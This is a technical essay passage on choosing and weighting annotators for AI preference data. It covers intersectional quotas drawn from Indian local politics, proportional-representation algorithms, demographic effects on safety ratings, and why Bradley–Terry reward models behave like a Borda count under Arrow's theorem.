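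Brulé and Tóth (2022), in *Do Quotas In Two Dimensions Improve Social Equality?*, found that women held just 5% of the presidencies reserved for Scheduled Tribes, although women make up about half of that group. Members of Scheduled Tribes held 6% of the presidencies reserved for women, which is less striking because Scheduled Tribes make up less than a tenth of India's population.

A quota for women can also reduce the representation of disadvantaged castes. Khan's *The Power of Intersectionality* reports a finding by Alexander Lee and Varun Karekurve-Ramachandra that constituencies in Delhi reserved for women were less likely to elect leaders from marginalized ethnic groups. In the Netherlands, minority men were underrepresented and minority women overrepresented. Separate quotas can therefore hurt different intersectional groups in different places, and the totals for each attribute don't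 show which groups are affected.

Brulé and Tóth also studied how the quotas affected relations between castes. Their main survey asked 36,234 people in 241 villages across 17 states how easy it was to interact in public with members of other castes. A second survey asked 6,969 people in four states whether they would be comfortable marrying someone from another caste. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, relative to villages with no reservation. The last row is the sum of the paper's estimates for the two separate quotas and for the extra effect of combining them.

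| Presidency reserved for | Find interaction easy | Comfortable with marriage across castes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline) | 72.2% | 23.4% |
| Women | +4.3 | −1.0 |
| Scheduled Tribes | −20.3 | −7.8 |
| Women from Scheduled Tribes | −4.5 | +3.7 |

The paper's main results are the extra effects of combining the quotas, which are 10.5 to 11.9 points for interaction, depending on the analysis, and 12.5 points for marriage. Both are statistically significant. But for interaction, the double quota mostly undoes the harm associated with the tribal quota, and the estimate remains below that for villages with no reservation. Brulé and Tóth caution that double quotas do not do better on every measure.

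The comparison between the two kinds of tribal reservation is the most reliable, because many states choose the presidencies for women at random, or nearly so, within each caste category. Tribal reservations depend on the local population, so the researchers had to match similar villages and control for other differences when comparing them with unreserved villages.

The results for conflict are weaker. Tribal quotas raised the chance that people reported a caste conflict by 16 to 19 percentage points, and the double quota lowered it by 4 percentage points compared with the tribal quota, but neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. The double quota significantly increased political participation, by half a standard deviation overall and almost three quarters of a standard deviation among women.

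In the 2022 paper, the benefit of women's quotas for interaction between castes faded and then reversed in later electoral periods. The later benefit of double quotas was clear only among women from Scheduled Tribes, who were 22 to 37 points more likely to find interaction easy than after a tribal quota alone. *Do multi-dimensional quotas improve social equality?* (Brule and Toth, 2025), the published version, concludes more firmly that women's quotas help temporarily, tribal quotas worsen relations, and double quotas durably improve them.

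Brulé and Tóth attribute the improvement to changing norms about whom it is acceptable to exclude. They found no general change in the distribution of public benefits that could explain it. In interviews, villagers described women from Scheduled Tribes as mediators in disputes and credited the women's campaign against alcohol with reducing conflict. But reforms that change who gains access to power often fail to change who exercises it. Chauchard, Brulé and Heinze (2025) examine why in *Inclusive reforms as levers for social exclusion*.

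The finding about who fills the reserved places is the most relevant to tuning a language model, because a developer who recruits women in one campaign and members of an ethnic minority in another could easily end up with few women from that minority. The effects on village life are less relevant because they depend on a president who lives among the voters, and annotators have no comparable contact with the people they represent.

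### Searching for the worst gap

Reserving places for every intersection soon becomes impractical, but measuring representation doesn't require a quota for each one. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, propose a measure based on the worst gap in a whole family of groups. They developed it for image search, where a query such as "a photo of a programmer" returns a set of pictures of people. For a set R of k items, a reference population Q and a family C of functions, the measure is

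MPR(C, R, Q) = max over c in C of | (1/k) · Σ c(x) − E[c(X)] |

The sum covers the items x in R, and E is the average over the reference population. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the two terms are the group's share of the items and its share of the population. (For an infinite family, the maximum becomes a supremum, the smallest number that no gap exceeds.)

MPR depends on which groups the family contains. For the policy at the start of this section, MPR is zero if the family contains only the young, old, urban and rural groups. If we add the four intersections, it rises to 10 percentage points. If we also add combinations of intersections, it rises to 20 points, because young urban and old rural people together get 90% of the answers but make up 70% of the population.

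In 2018, in work on auditing classifiers, Michael Kearns and colleagues used the term "fairness gerrymandering" for systems that look fair to each group on its own but treat some of their subgroups unfairly. An auditor can guard against this by searching a large family of groups for the one that fares worst. One standard, multiaccuracy, requires prediction errors to average out to nearly zero within every group in the family. Multicalibration requires this even among the people in each group who receive the same prediction.

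In the running example, a predictor that uses only age would predict a 20% chance that a young person prefers B to A and a 100% chance that an old person does. Both are correct on average. An audit by place would find that the predictor underestimates rural people's support for B by 20 points. An audit of intersections would find an error of 80 points for young rural people, who all prefer B.

Oesterling and colleagues use the same kind of search to choose images. Their algorithm, MOPR, starts with the images most similar to the query and looks for the function in the family with the largest gap. It then adds a limit on that gap, selects the images again and repeats until the worst gap is small enough. It limits only the gaps it finds, so nobody has to list every intersection in advance.

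Usually the reference population is itself a sample, and a richer family requires a larger one. The relevant measure of richness is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of people that its groups can divide in every possible way. To estimate MPR within ε for M queries, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of the following size is enough:

m ≥ 32 · VC(C)/ε² + log(2M/δ)/ε²

This formula codes membership as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so an error of 5 points in a group's share corresponds to ε = 0.1. Combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes can define about 59,000 groups, such as young people, young rural people or young rural women, but the VC dimension of this family of groups is only 10. For one query and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 32,400 people. If the family also includes every possible union of the 1,024 groups defined by all ten attributes, its VC dimension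 is 1,024, and the formula gives 3.3 million. Oesterling and colleagues describe the bound as conservative. For the smaller family, a standard calculation based on the number of groups gives only about 3,000.

In one experiment, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from each of five racial categories, so each of the ten combinations of gender and race should have made up 10% of the images. The table gives averages over ten occupation queries, with 50 images per query. MMR is an earlier method that selects images one at a time, balancing similarity to the query against variety.

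| Method | Women | Smallest intersection | Largest intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar images | 32.2% | 1.4% | 21.2% |
| MMR | 35.4% | 2.6% | 28.8% |
| MOPR | 50.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |

MOPR did much better than the other methods, but it balanced individual attributes more exactly than their intersections. Every query returned exactly 50% women and 20% from each racial category, while Asian women averaged 7% and Asian men 13%. The paper's main experiments searched over linear functions, which would produce this pattern. The average of a linear function of separate race and gender labels depends only on the marginal shares, so such a search cannot detect a gap that appears only in an intersection. Detecting such a gap requires functions that combine attributes, such as decision trees that split people by gender and then by race. The researchers also tested decision trees and neural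 networks.

They also compared MOPR with four other methods on three face datasets, using a fourth, FairFace, as the reference population. At the same similarity to the query, MOPR had smaller gaps than the others. It brought the worst gap close to zero on the dataset that had its own labels for age, gender and race. Larger gaps remained on the other two, possibly because classifiers predicted some of the labels.

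### Sparse data and unstable categories

Finer groups have fewer members. In a representative pool of 100 annotators, about ten would be young and rural. If half of the young rural population prefers a response, estimating that share from ten people gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 intersections, so a pool of 1,000 annotators averages less than one person in each.

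MPR only partly avoids this problem. It measures gaps as a share of the whole, so a model that completely excludes a group making up 1% of the population creates a gap of one percentage point, which a sample accurate to within five points cannot reliably detect. MPR can cover thousands of groups with a moderate sample because it tolerates errors larger than many of those groups. Methods that learn across overlapping groups can get more from the same data, but only by assuming that the groups have something in common.

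The categories can also change. Carvalho and colleagues warn that people may keep demanding new attributes, that some may misreport their identity to qualify, and that quotas may reinforce existing divisions. Brulé and Tóth's findings favour double quotas, but they oppose ever narrower ones for a similar reason. To make two datasets compatible, the image experiments had to merge the East and Southeast Asian categories into "Asian" and put Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others". Equal representation for "Others" therefore does not guarantee that Middle Eastern people appear.

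These objections are more serious for quotas than for audits. A quota needs a fixed list of categories and a number for each, and it gives people a reason to claim membership. An audit can cover many overlapping groups without entitling any of them to a place, and the auditor can easily change the list. Sparse data doesn't justify relying on single attributes either. If there are too few young rural annotators to tell whether a model represents them, correct totals for young people and for rural people won't show whether it does.

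A developer could therefore set quotas for a few intersections that are large enough to measure or that have a history of exclusion, as India does for women from Scheduled Tribes. Audits could cover the other intersections, down to the smallest group size the sample supports. The developer should publish that minimum size, because the audit provides no evidence about smaller groups.

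## Choosing annotators, and how well groups predict their judgments

A developer who sets quotas for annotators must fill them from volunteers, who may not belong to the right combinations of groups. Quotas also help only to the extent that people's groups predict their judgments, so a panel could match the population on age, gender and ethnicity and still misrepresent its opinions.

### Finding a panel that meets several targets

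Lang and Skowron (2015), in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*, define the task formally. Each person in a pool has one value for every attribute, such as "urban" for place, and every value has a target share. The goal is to choose k people whose shares come as close as possible to the targets. One way to measure the distance is to add up the misses:

loss(A) = Σ | r(A, v) − π(v) |

Here r(A, v) is the share of panel A with the value v, π(v) is the target share, and the sum covers every value of every attribute. Another measure is the largest single gap between a panel share and its target. In Chile the difficulty came from rounding votes to whole seats, but in choosing annotators it comes mainly from the pool of available people.

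In the paper's example, a research department wants four people from a pool of ten. After rounding, it wants two women and two men, one junior and three senior researchers, one local and three external members, and two people from research area A with one each from B and C. The pool has enough people to meet any one of these targets, but no four people meet them all. Both candidates from area C are junior, so the other three members have to be senior. The senior candidates from area A are all men and those from B are all women, so the member from C has to be a woman. The only woman from C is local, and so is at least one of any two senior men from A. The department therefore has to accept a miss somewhere, for instance by taking two local members instead of one. (The paper lists other committees as optimal, but their total misses are larger.)

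A limited pool of volunteers can reverse the intended proportions. This violates non-reversal, the requirement that a group with a higher target never gets fewer seats than one with a lower target. If the organisers of a three-person panel want 35% young people, 65% old people and only urban people, but the volunteers are three young urban and three old rural people, every possible panel will have either more young people than old or more rural people than urban.

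| Panel | Total miss | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 young urban | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 2 young urban, 1 old rural | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 young urban, 2 old rural | 1.37 | 0.67 |
| 3 old rural | 2.70 | 1.00 |

By either measure, all of the best panels have more young people than old, although the organisers wanted nearly twice as many old people. Every old volunteer is also rural, so adding one improves the match on age but worsens it on place.

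Non-reversal holds again if the pool contains at least k people for each combination of attributes, because the organisers can then treat each attribute separately. But with a panel of k = 100 and ten yes-or-no attributes, the pool would need at least 102,400 volunteers.

Deciding whether a pool contains a perfect panel is NP-complete, even if every attribute has only two values. The proof uses a close relative of the triples problem behind the Chilean result. Each item becomes a yes-or-no attribute, and each triple becomes a candidate with the attributes for its three items. If the target is one panel member with each attribute, a perfect panel is a set of triples that includes every item exactly once. The difficulty therefore grows with the number of attributes. For large problems, Lang and Skowron propose starting with a random panel and swapping a few members at a time as long as that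 reduces the loss.

### Drawing the panel by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies face this problem regularly. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, typically get responses from 2% to 5%, and draw a panel from the volunteers. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others, so the organisers set a minimum and maximum number of panel members for each gender, age group and so on. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) shows how to meet these quotas while keeping the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible.

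Suppose 100 people volunteer for the ten-person panel from the running example, which must have 5 young, 5 old, 6 urban and 4 rural members. Only 20 of the volunteers are rural, so they must average a 20% chance of selection, while the 80 urban volunteers average 7.5%. Flanigan and colleagues define the fairest lottery as the one that makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

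| Intersection | Volunteers | Average seats | Each volunteer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young urban | 50 | 3.75 | 7.5% |
| Old rural | 10 | 2.75 | 27.5% |
| Old urban | 30 | 2.25 | 7.5% |
| Young rural | 10 | 1.25 | 12.5% |

Real pools allow far too many panels to list, so the researchers' algorithm, LEXIMIN, starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then searches for the panel that would most improve fairness, adds it and recomputes the lottery. When no other panel would help, the lottery is as fair as any lottery over all possible panels, and the organisers draw one panel from it.

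Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real assemblies to compare LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an older algorithm that adds people one at a time and tries to avoid breaking a quota later. One assembly had 110 places for 1,727 volunteers, so equal chances would have been 6.4% each. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a 2.6% chance under LEXIMIN and at most a 0.03% chance under LEGACY. The people LEGACY almost never chose tended to have several attributes that were too common among the volunteers, so LEGACY met every quota while nearly excluding people with certain combinations of attributes.

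LEXIMIN equalises volunteers' chances of selection, which does not guarantee intersections their share of seats. In the lottery above, young rural people average 1.25 seats instead of 1 because of who volunteered. The individual chances also do not determine how often no young rural person is selected. With the same chance for every volunteer, the lottery could seat one young rural member 75% of the time and two 25% of the time, or two 62.5% of the time and none 37.5% of the time.

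*Maximally Random Sortition* criticises the 2021 method for leaving this choice to details of the implementation. It proposes using the most random lottery that gives each person the required chance of selection, and there is only one such lottery. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) mentions a compromise in which organisers set joint quotas for gender and race and a separate quota for income.

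LEXIMIN is also open to manipulation. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) attributes this to LEXIMIN raising low selection chances without regard to high ones. In the example, an old urban volunteer could raise their chance of selection from 7.5% to about 25% by claiming to live in the countryside. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, note that paid annotators with several nationalities may report whichever one earns the highest wages.

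### How much groups explain

To test whether groups predict judgments, researchers need to know who made each judgment. Saakyan and colleagues searched for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and their countries. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight datasets qualified, and none had a sample balanced by both culture and demographics.

The table shows three of the eight, along with Community Alignment, a preference dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). *MixDPO* (2026) reports that PRISM also records its annotators' values. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents DIVE.

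| Dataset | What people judged | People | Judges per item | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Their own conversations with chatbots | Over 1,500 | 1 | More than ten countries |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | About 52 | US and India, balanced for each conversation |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | About 32 | US and UK, equal numbers in each demographic intersection |
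| Community Alignment | Which of four responses is best | 3,603 | Several for shared prompts | US, Italy, France, Brazil and India |

PRISM has the most varied annotators of the three safety datasets, but each annotator rated only their own conversations. If one group gives lower ratings, its members may be stricter, or they may have had worse conversations. DICES and DIVE avoid this problem because many people rated each item.

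For each of eight datasets, Saakyan and colleagues modelled a rating as the sum of an effect of the item, the rater's general strictness and chance. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained only 5.25% of the variation in strictness on average. Adding the rater's cultural zone instead (a group of countries with similar values in international surveys) explained 5.08%. Each addition significantly improved the model in six datasets.

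Matching a panel to the population adds little precision when group membership explains so little of the variation in judgments. If attributes explain 5% of the variance in annotators' strictness, a matched panel of 100 estimates average strictness about as precisely as 105 people drawn at random. Quotas are more useful for correcting for a skewed recruitment pool, because recruiting more people from the same pool does not remove its bias.

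Groups that differ little in general strictness can also disagree widely about particular items. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Of the Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and each group had only about two dozen raters, so the gap is not typical. But Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, without adequate cultural representation, about 10% of the items they examined would pass as safe even though people from some cultures find them unsafe. They also found that language models could not reliably replace diverse raters but could help identify the items that most need them.

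### How much intersections add

Homan and colleagues analysed ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people, which became the DICES data. Their first model treated race, gender, age and education separately, and the second let the effect of race depend on the others. The variables explained 28.1% of the variation in ratings in the first model and 29.7% in the second. Both figures include the phase of data collection, which had some of the largest effects, so demographics alone explain less. When the individual rater and conversation were also included, each model explained 60.4%.

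Raters who share every recorded trait still differ widely under the intersectional model. Suppose a typical rater with certain traits would call a conversation unsafe half the time. A rater with the same traits who is one standard deviation stricter would do so an estimated 79% of the time. The estimate is 82% under the model with separate attributes, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

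The paper nonetheless reports strong intersectional effects, mainly for South Asian and East Asian women, but the evidence for them is mixed. Of the model's 35 terms that combine race with gender, age or education, only one has a 95% interval that excludes zero. In that one, East Asian women were less likely to call a conversation unsafe than expected from the separate effects of race and gender. One or two such results in 35 could easily arise by chance. The finding about less educated Indigenous raters depends on a group of ten people. The effect of race varied more clearly with the phase of data collection. The last phase had more harmful conversations, which again suggests that group differences depend on the item being rated.

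DIVE is better suited to this question because it has equal numbers of annotators in every intersection. It uses a cohesion score that is above 1 if members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. Women scored 1.04, Black women 1.12 and Black members of Generation Z 1.38. Grouping annotators by gender alone therefore misses a good deal of agreement, but comparing Black women with all women does not show whether combining race and gender captures more agreement than race alone.

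How well demographics predict judgments also depends on the kind of question, so a developer cannot assume that the attributes that divide people on one task will divide them on another. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found low agreement on DICES (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), yet demographics predicted the ratings weakly. Agreement was similarly low (0.27) in a dataset on toxic comments, but there demographics, especially age, predicted ratings much better. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between actions in everyday situations, and their tendency to favour actions that showed a given trait was similar in every recorded group.

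People who share every recorded trait still differ so much that a single young rural annotator may be a poor guide to young rural people, even if the panel has the right number of them.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model may also fail to reflect the people who trained it. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) audited seven open reward models, mostly from 2023, by having them score each possible answer to survey questions. Yang converted the scores into probabilities, using the same exponential formula as the Bradley–Terry model, and compared them with how people had answered. The result ranges from 0, when the two distributions are as far apart as possible, to 1, when they are identical.

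The audit used 493 questions from US opinion surveys and data from PRISM, each with 60 demographic groups. Agreement with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. Agreement depended much more on the reward model than on the group.

The order of the groups was more stable. On the US surveys, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean that every model ranked the groups identically. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. On PRISM, the correlations within each attribute were lower, from 0.08 to 0.66. Even where the order is consistent, the gaps between groups may be small, because ranks don't measure their size.

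The differences between models partly depend on the scale of their scores. A lead of 0.41 matches a 60% majority. Multiplying all scores by ten would raise that lead to 4.1, which implies a 98% majority, and the model would look unrepresentative. But if the developers also multiplied the penalty λ by ten, they would get the same policy. Some of the gap between 0.732 and 0.930 may therefore reflect how spread out the scores are rather than whose opinions they favour.

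Yang also tried telling the reward models which group to represent, for example by adding a description of a person to the prompt. This did not reliably improve agreement with that group, and most models did better without it. The audit reports results only for single attributes, so it cannot show how well the models represent people with particular combinations of attributes. It also does not compare each model's opinions with those of its own annotators, so it does not show how much a more representative panel would have helped.

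### What annotators are for

Whether a panel should be proportional depends on why the developer consults it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or have authority to decide how the model should behave. Evidence about facts calls for a different panel than evidence about a community's views.

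| Role | Whom to recruit | Should groups have proportional shares? | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | No | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | No, though diversity can help | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community's views | Normally a representative sample | Normally yes | As part of the answer |
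| Authority | A random, representative group | Yes | As a conflict to settle fairly |

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers that year let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement, an approach Coyne classifies as evidence. Jury learning, also from 2022, is closer to authority because the developer must explicitly choose which groups decide and in what proportions.

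When annotators provide evidence about facts, diversity matters more than proportional representation, since people may notice harms that others overlook. If young rural people know of a danger that nobody else recognises, one of them may be enough to report it, whatever their share of the population. Diversity alone does not give annotators the authority to make decisions. Coyne argues that, because annotators are not elected, this authority rests on random, representative selection and on the developer's consent. Small minorities may even deserve more influence than their numbers would give them.

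Equal chances of selection matter most when annotators are given authority over the decision, because they give everyone a similar opportunity to take part. Since group membership only weakly predicts judgments, a large random sample may estimate a community's views almost as well as a carefully matched one. But when annotators have authority, groups can be entitled to their places even if filling them differently would hardly change the result.

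One objection to the authority view is that annotators work for the designers and so cannot have authority over them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise them, and that developers could likewise stay out of the process once they have set it up. The comparison is convincing only if the developer must follow the panel's judgments, because a panel whose judgments the developer can discard at will is only advisory, however representative it is.

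Coyne also warns against mixing incompatible roles. A developer who recruits a representative panel and then removes members for disagreeing with the designers undermines the reason for recruiting it, and may appear to share responsibility with the public while keeping control. Even ordinary quality checks can raise this problem. Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters as unreliable after checking for unusual disagreement, repetitive answers and odd working speeds. They inspected each case by hand, but unusual disagreement could also reflect a minority view.

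Coyne recommends separate feedback processes for different kinds of questions. Designers could decide the model's tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge medical facts, a sample of the community could say what is offensive, and a representative panel could decide when the model should take a stance on political controversies. The developer would still have to decide how much weight each process gets in training. Coyne suggests asking whether that decision, too, belongs to the designers, calls for evidence or needs a panel with authority.

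## One reward model trained on pooled comparisons

Even when developers choose their annotators carefully, they usually pool all the comparisons and fit a single reward model to them. This fitting works like a voting rule. In the running example, it ranks B first, although only old rural people, 30% of the population, like B best.

The rule is easiest to see in an idealised case where the developers know what share of people prefers each response to each other one, all pairs count equally, and each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to compute its scores from the text, which adds further problems. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree, the model can even rank a response below one that everybody likes less.

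### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count

Each row below gives the share of people who prefer one response to each of the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| B | 60% | – | 80% | 90% | 2.3 |
| C | 50% | 20% | – | 90% | 1.6 |
| D | 40% | 10% | 10% | – | 0.6 |

Dividing each response's sum by three gives its Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The scores are 50% for A, 77% for B, 53% for C and 20% for D.

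To see why training ranks responses in this order, let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) will prefer y. The training loss for this pair is

−P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y))

If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the real one. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can reduce the total loss, so these differences must cancel out over all the other responses z:

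Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z)

The scores therefore reproduce the sum in each row of the table. Adding ½ to both sides, as if people had also compared y with itself, turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses, including y. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a larger row sum must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

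In the running example, the best-fitting scores are 2.03 for B, 1.20 for C, 1.09 for A and 0 for D. (Only the differences matter, so we can set the lowest score to zero.) These scores reproduce the sums but not the individual comparisons. The model predicts that 72% of people prefer B to A, when the real share is 60%, and that 70% prefer B to C, when the real share is 80%.

The Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable. B comes first because everyone ranks it first or second, while A is the favourite of 40% and the last choice of 30%. Whether this is good depends on the question. People may want a compromise from an answer about a shared budget, but critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

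Correcting the make-up of the annotator pool would not change the winner here unless the correction were very large. B stays first as long as young urban, old urban and young rural people each carry less than half of the total weight. The quotas and weights described in earlier sections can therefore work exactly as intended and still leave B ranked first.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the margin. The fitted model then ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. B wins all three of its contests, A and C win one each and tie with each other, and D wins none. Because B never loses in the data, no finite score for B fits best, and training keeps widening its lead until the developers stop it or some other limit applies.

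### From a lead in score to nearly all the probability

With a drift penalty of strength λ, the tuned policy is again proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). If the starting model gives the four responses equal probability, the scores above lead to these policies:

| Penalty λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 51% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 74% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.97% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

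At λ = 0.1, almost every user gets B. If we credit each answer to the groups that like it best, old people and rural people are each credited with almost all the answers, and young people and urban people with almost none.

A different starting model would hardly help at λ = 0.1, where tuning multiplies the odds of B against A by about 12,000. Even if the starting model gave A a hundred times as often as B, the tuned model would give B in more than 99% of the cases where it gave either. At λ = 1, tuning changes the odds only by a factor of 2.6, so the tuned model largely keeps the starting model's balance between A and B. A strong penalty thus keeps some variety, but it comes from the starting model as well as from the annotators.

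### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda score of a response depends on which alternatives people compare it with, and language models produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the pool also contains a paraphrase of B that everyone regards as equal to B. A gains another 0.4 and C another 0.2, so A overtakes C by 1.9 to 1.8, although nobody's preferences have changed and the population is still evenly split between the two. Extra copies of D would have the opposite effect, because C does better than A against D.

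Adding any number of copies of any response leaves B first in this population, because none of its rivals does better than B against any opponent. In other populations, adding a reworded answer can change the winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five annotators and three responses, E, F and G. Two annotators rank them E, F, G, and three rank them G, E, F. Nobody places G between E and F, so F could be a slightly worse version of E. Without F, G beats E by 60% to 40%. Adding F puts E first, with a sum of 1.4 against 1.2 for G, because every annotator prefers E to F.

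Halpern and colleagues describe a proposal by Procaccia and colleagues to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. The method represents each response as a point in space and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. B and its paraphrase would then split the weight that B had alone, and C would again be ahead of A. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the fitted scores, provided that the space is bounded, people's preferences change smoothly across it and the loss includes a small penalty on large scores.

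The remedy depends on how the developers measure distance between responses. Two answers about immigration may differ only by a "not", and a measure based on wording would treat them as near-duplicates. When developers choose which responses count as the same answer, they are therefore also partly choosing how much weight each view gets.

### Arrow's theorem and reward functions

A reward function also gives a complete ranking of the responses, so Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that turns people's rankings into one. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, list the five conditions that no such rule can satisfy together:

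- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers y to z, the result ranks y above z.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of y and z in the result depends only on how people order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Transitivity: if the result ranks x above y and y above z, it ranks x above z.

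Scores are numbers, so they always produce a transitive ranking. The Borda ranking also satisfies the other conditions except independence. Suppose old rural people change their ranking from B, C, D, A to B, C, A, D. They still prefer C to A, but A now beats D more often, so A's sum rises from 1.5 to 1.8 and passes C's, which stays at 1.6. The order of A and C has reversed because one group changed its opinion about A and D.

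A standard proof of the theorem uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive over a pair of options if the result matches its members' preference whenever they all prefer one option and everyone else prefers the other. By unanimity, the group containing everyone is decisive over every pair. One can show that any group that is decisive over one pair is decisive over all of them.

A decisive group with more than one member can be split into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Suppose G₁ ranks three options x, y, z, G₂ ranks them y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them z, x, y. The whole decisive group prefers y to z, so the result ranks y above z. If the result also ranks y above x, it follows G₂ against everyone else, so G₂ is decisive. Otherwise, transitivity puts x above z, which only G₁ prefers, so G₁ is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves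 one decisive person, who is a dictator.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule can align a model while treating all annotators equally. The theorem does not show this. The Borda count and majority voting both treat all annotators equally. The Borda count violates independence and majority voting violates transitivity, and a developer can have good reasons to prefer one to the other. Mishra's advice that developers should publish the voting rule they use does not depend on this reading of the theorem.

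One way around the theorem is to weaken independence. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that any rule without dictators or vetoes has to do this, and Bradley–Terry training already does. Another way is to restrict the possible combinations of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which deals with ranking AI models on several benchmarks, uses a 1966 condition from Amartya Sen that guarantees transitive majority preferences. Language model developers cannot ensure that their users' opinions meet this condition, but majority preferences can be transitive without it, as in the running example.

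Arrow also assumes that the rule uses only each person's ranking of the options. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that more rules become possible if we can compare gains and losses between people, such as by judging that one person gains more from a change than another loses. Pairwise choices do not provide these comparisons without further assumptions.

Finally, Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, while a policy can give different answers with different probabilities. Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue more generally in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that results from social choice need adjusting before they apply to RLHF. Conitzer and colleagues note that a related theorem covers rules that choose a single winner, so asking for one best response instead of a ranking does not escape this kind of impossibility result.

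Mishra also uses a theorem by Sen, which shows that a rule can't always follow unanimous preferences and also give even two people the final say on one private matter each. Suppose a model can call a political party fascist, deny that it is fascist or stay neutral. Annotator 1 ranks neutral first, then fascist, then not fascist. Annotator 2 ranks fascist first, then not fascist, then neutral. If Annotator 1 decides between neutral and fascist, neutral wins. If Annotator 2 decides between neutral and not fascist, not fascist wins. But both annotators prefer fascist to not fascist, so the result is a cycle in which every option loses to another. (Mishra has Annotator 2 rank not fascist first, then neutral, then fascist, which produces no conflict.) The theorem is less of a concern for a shared reward function, because a choice between two answers that everyone receives is not private to anybody.

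### Majority cycles

Arrow's theorem covers every possible rule. Liu and colleagues prove a more specific result about the most obvious requirement for a reward function, that it score y higher than z whenever a majority prefers y to z. If there are no ties, a reward function that meets this requirement exists exactly when the majority preferences do not form a cycle.

A population from Mishra's paper has one. Call the responses X, Y and Z.

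| Share of population | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | X | Y | Z |
| 45% | Y | Z | X |
| 25% | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 55% to 45%, Y beats Z by 75% to 25%, and Z beats X by 70% to 30%. To match all three majorities, a reward function would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible. Bradley–Terry training still returns scores. The win rates sum to 0.85 for X, 1.20 for Y and 0.95 for Z, so it ranks Y first and X last, although a majority prefers X to Y.

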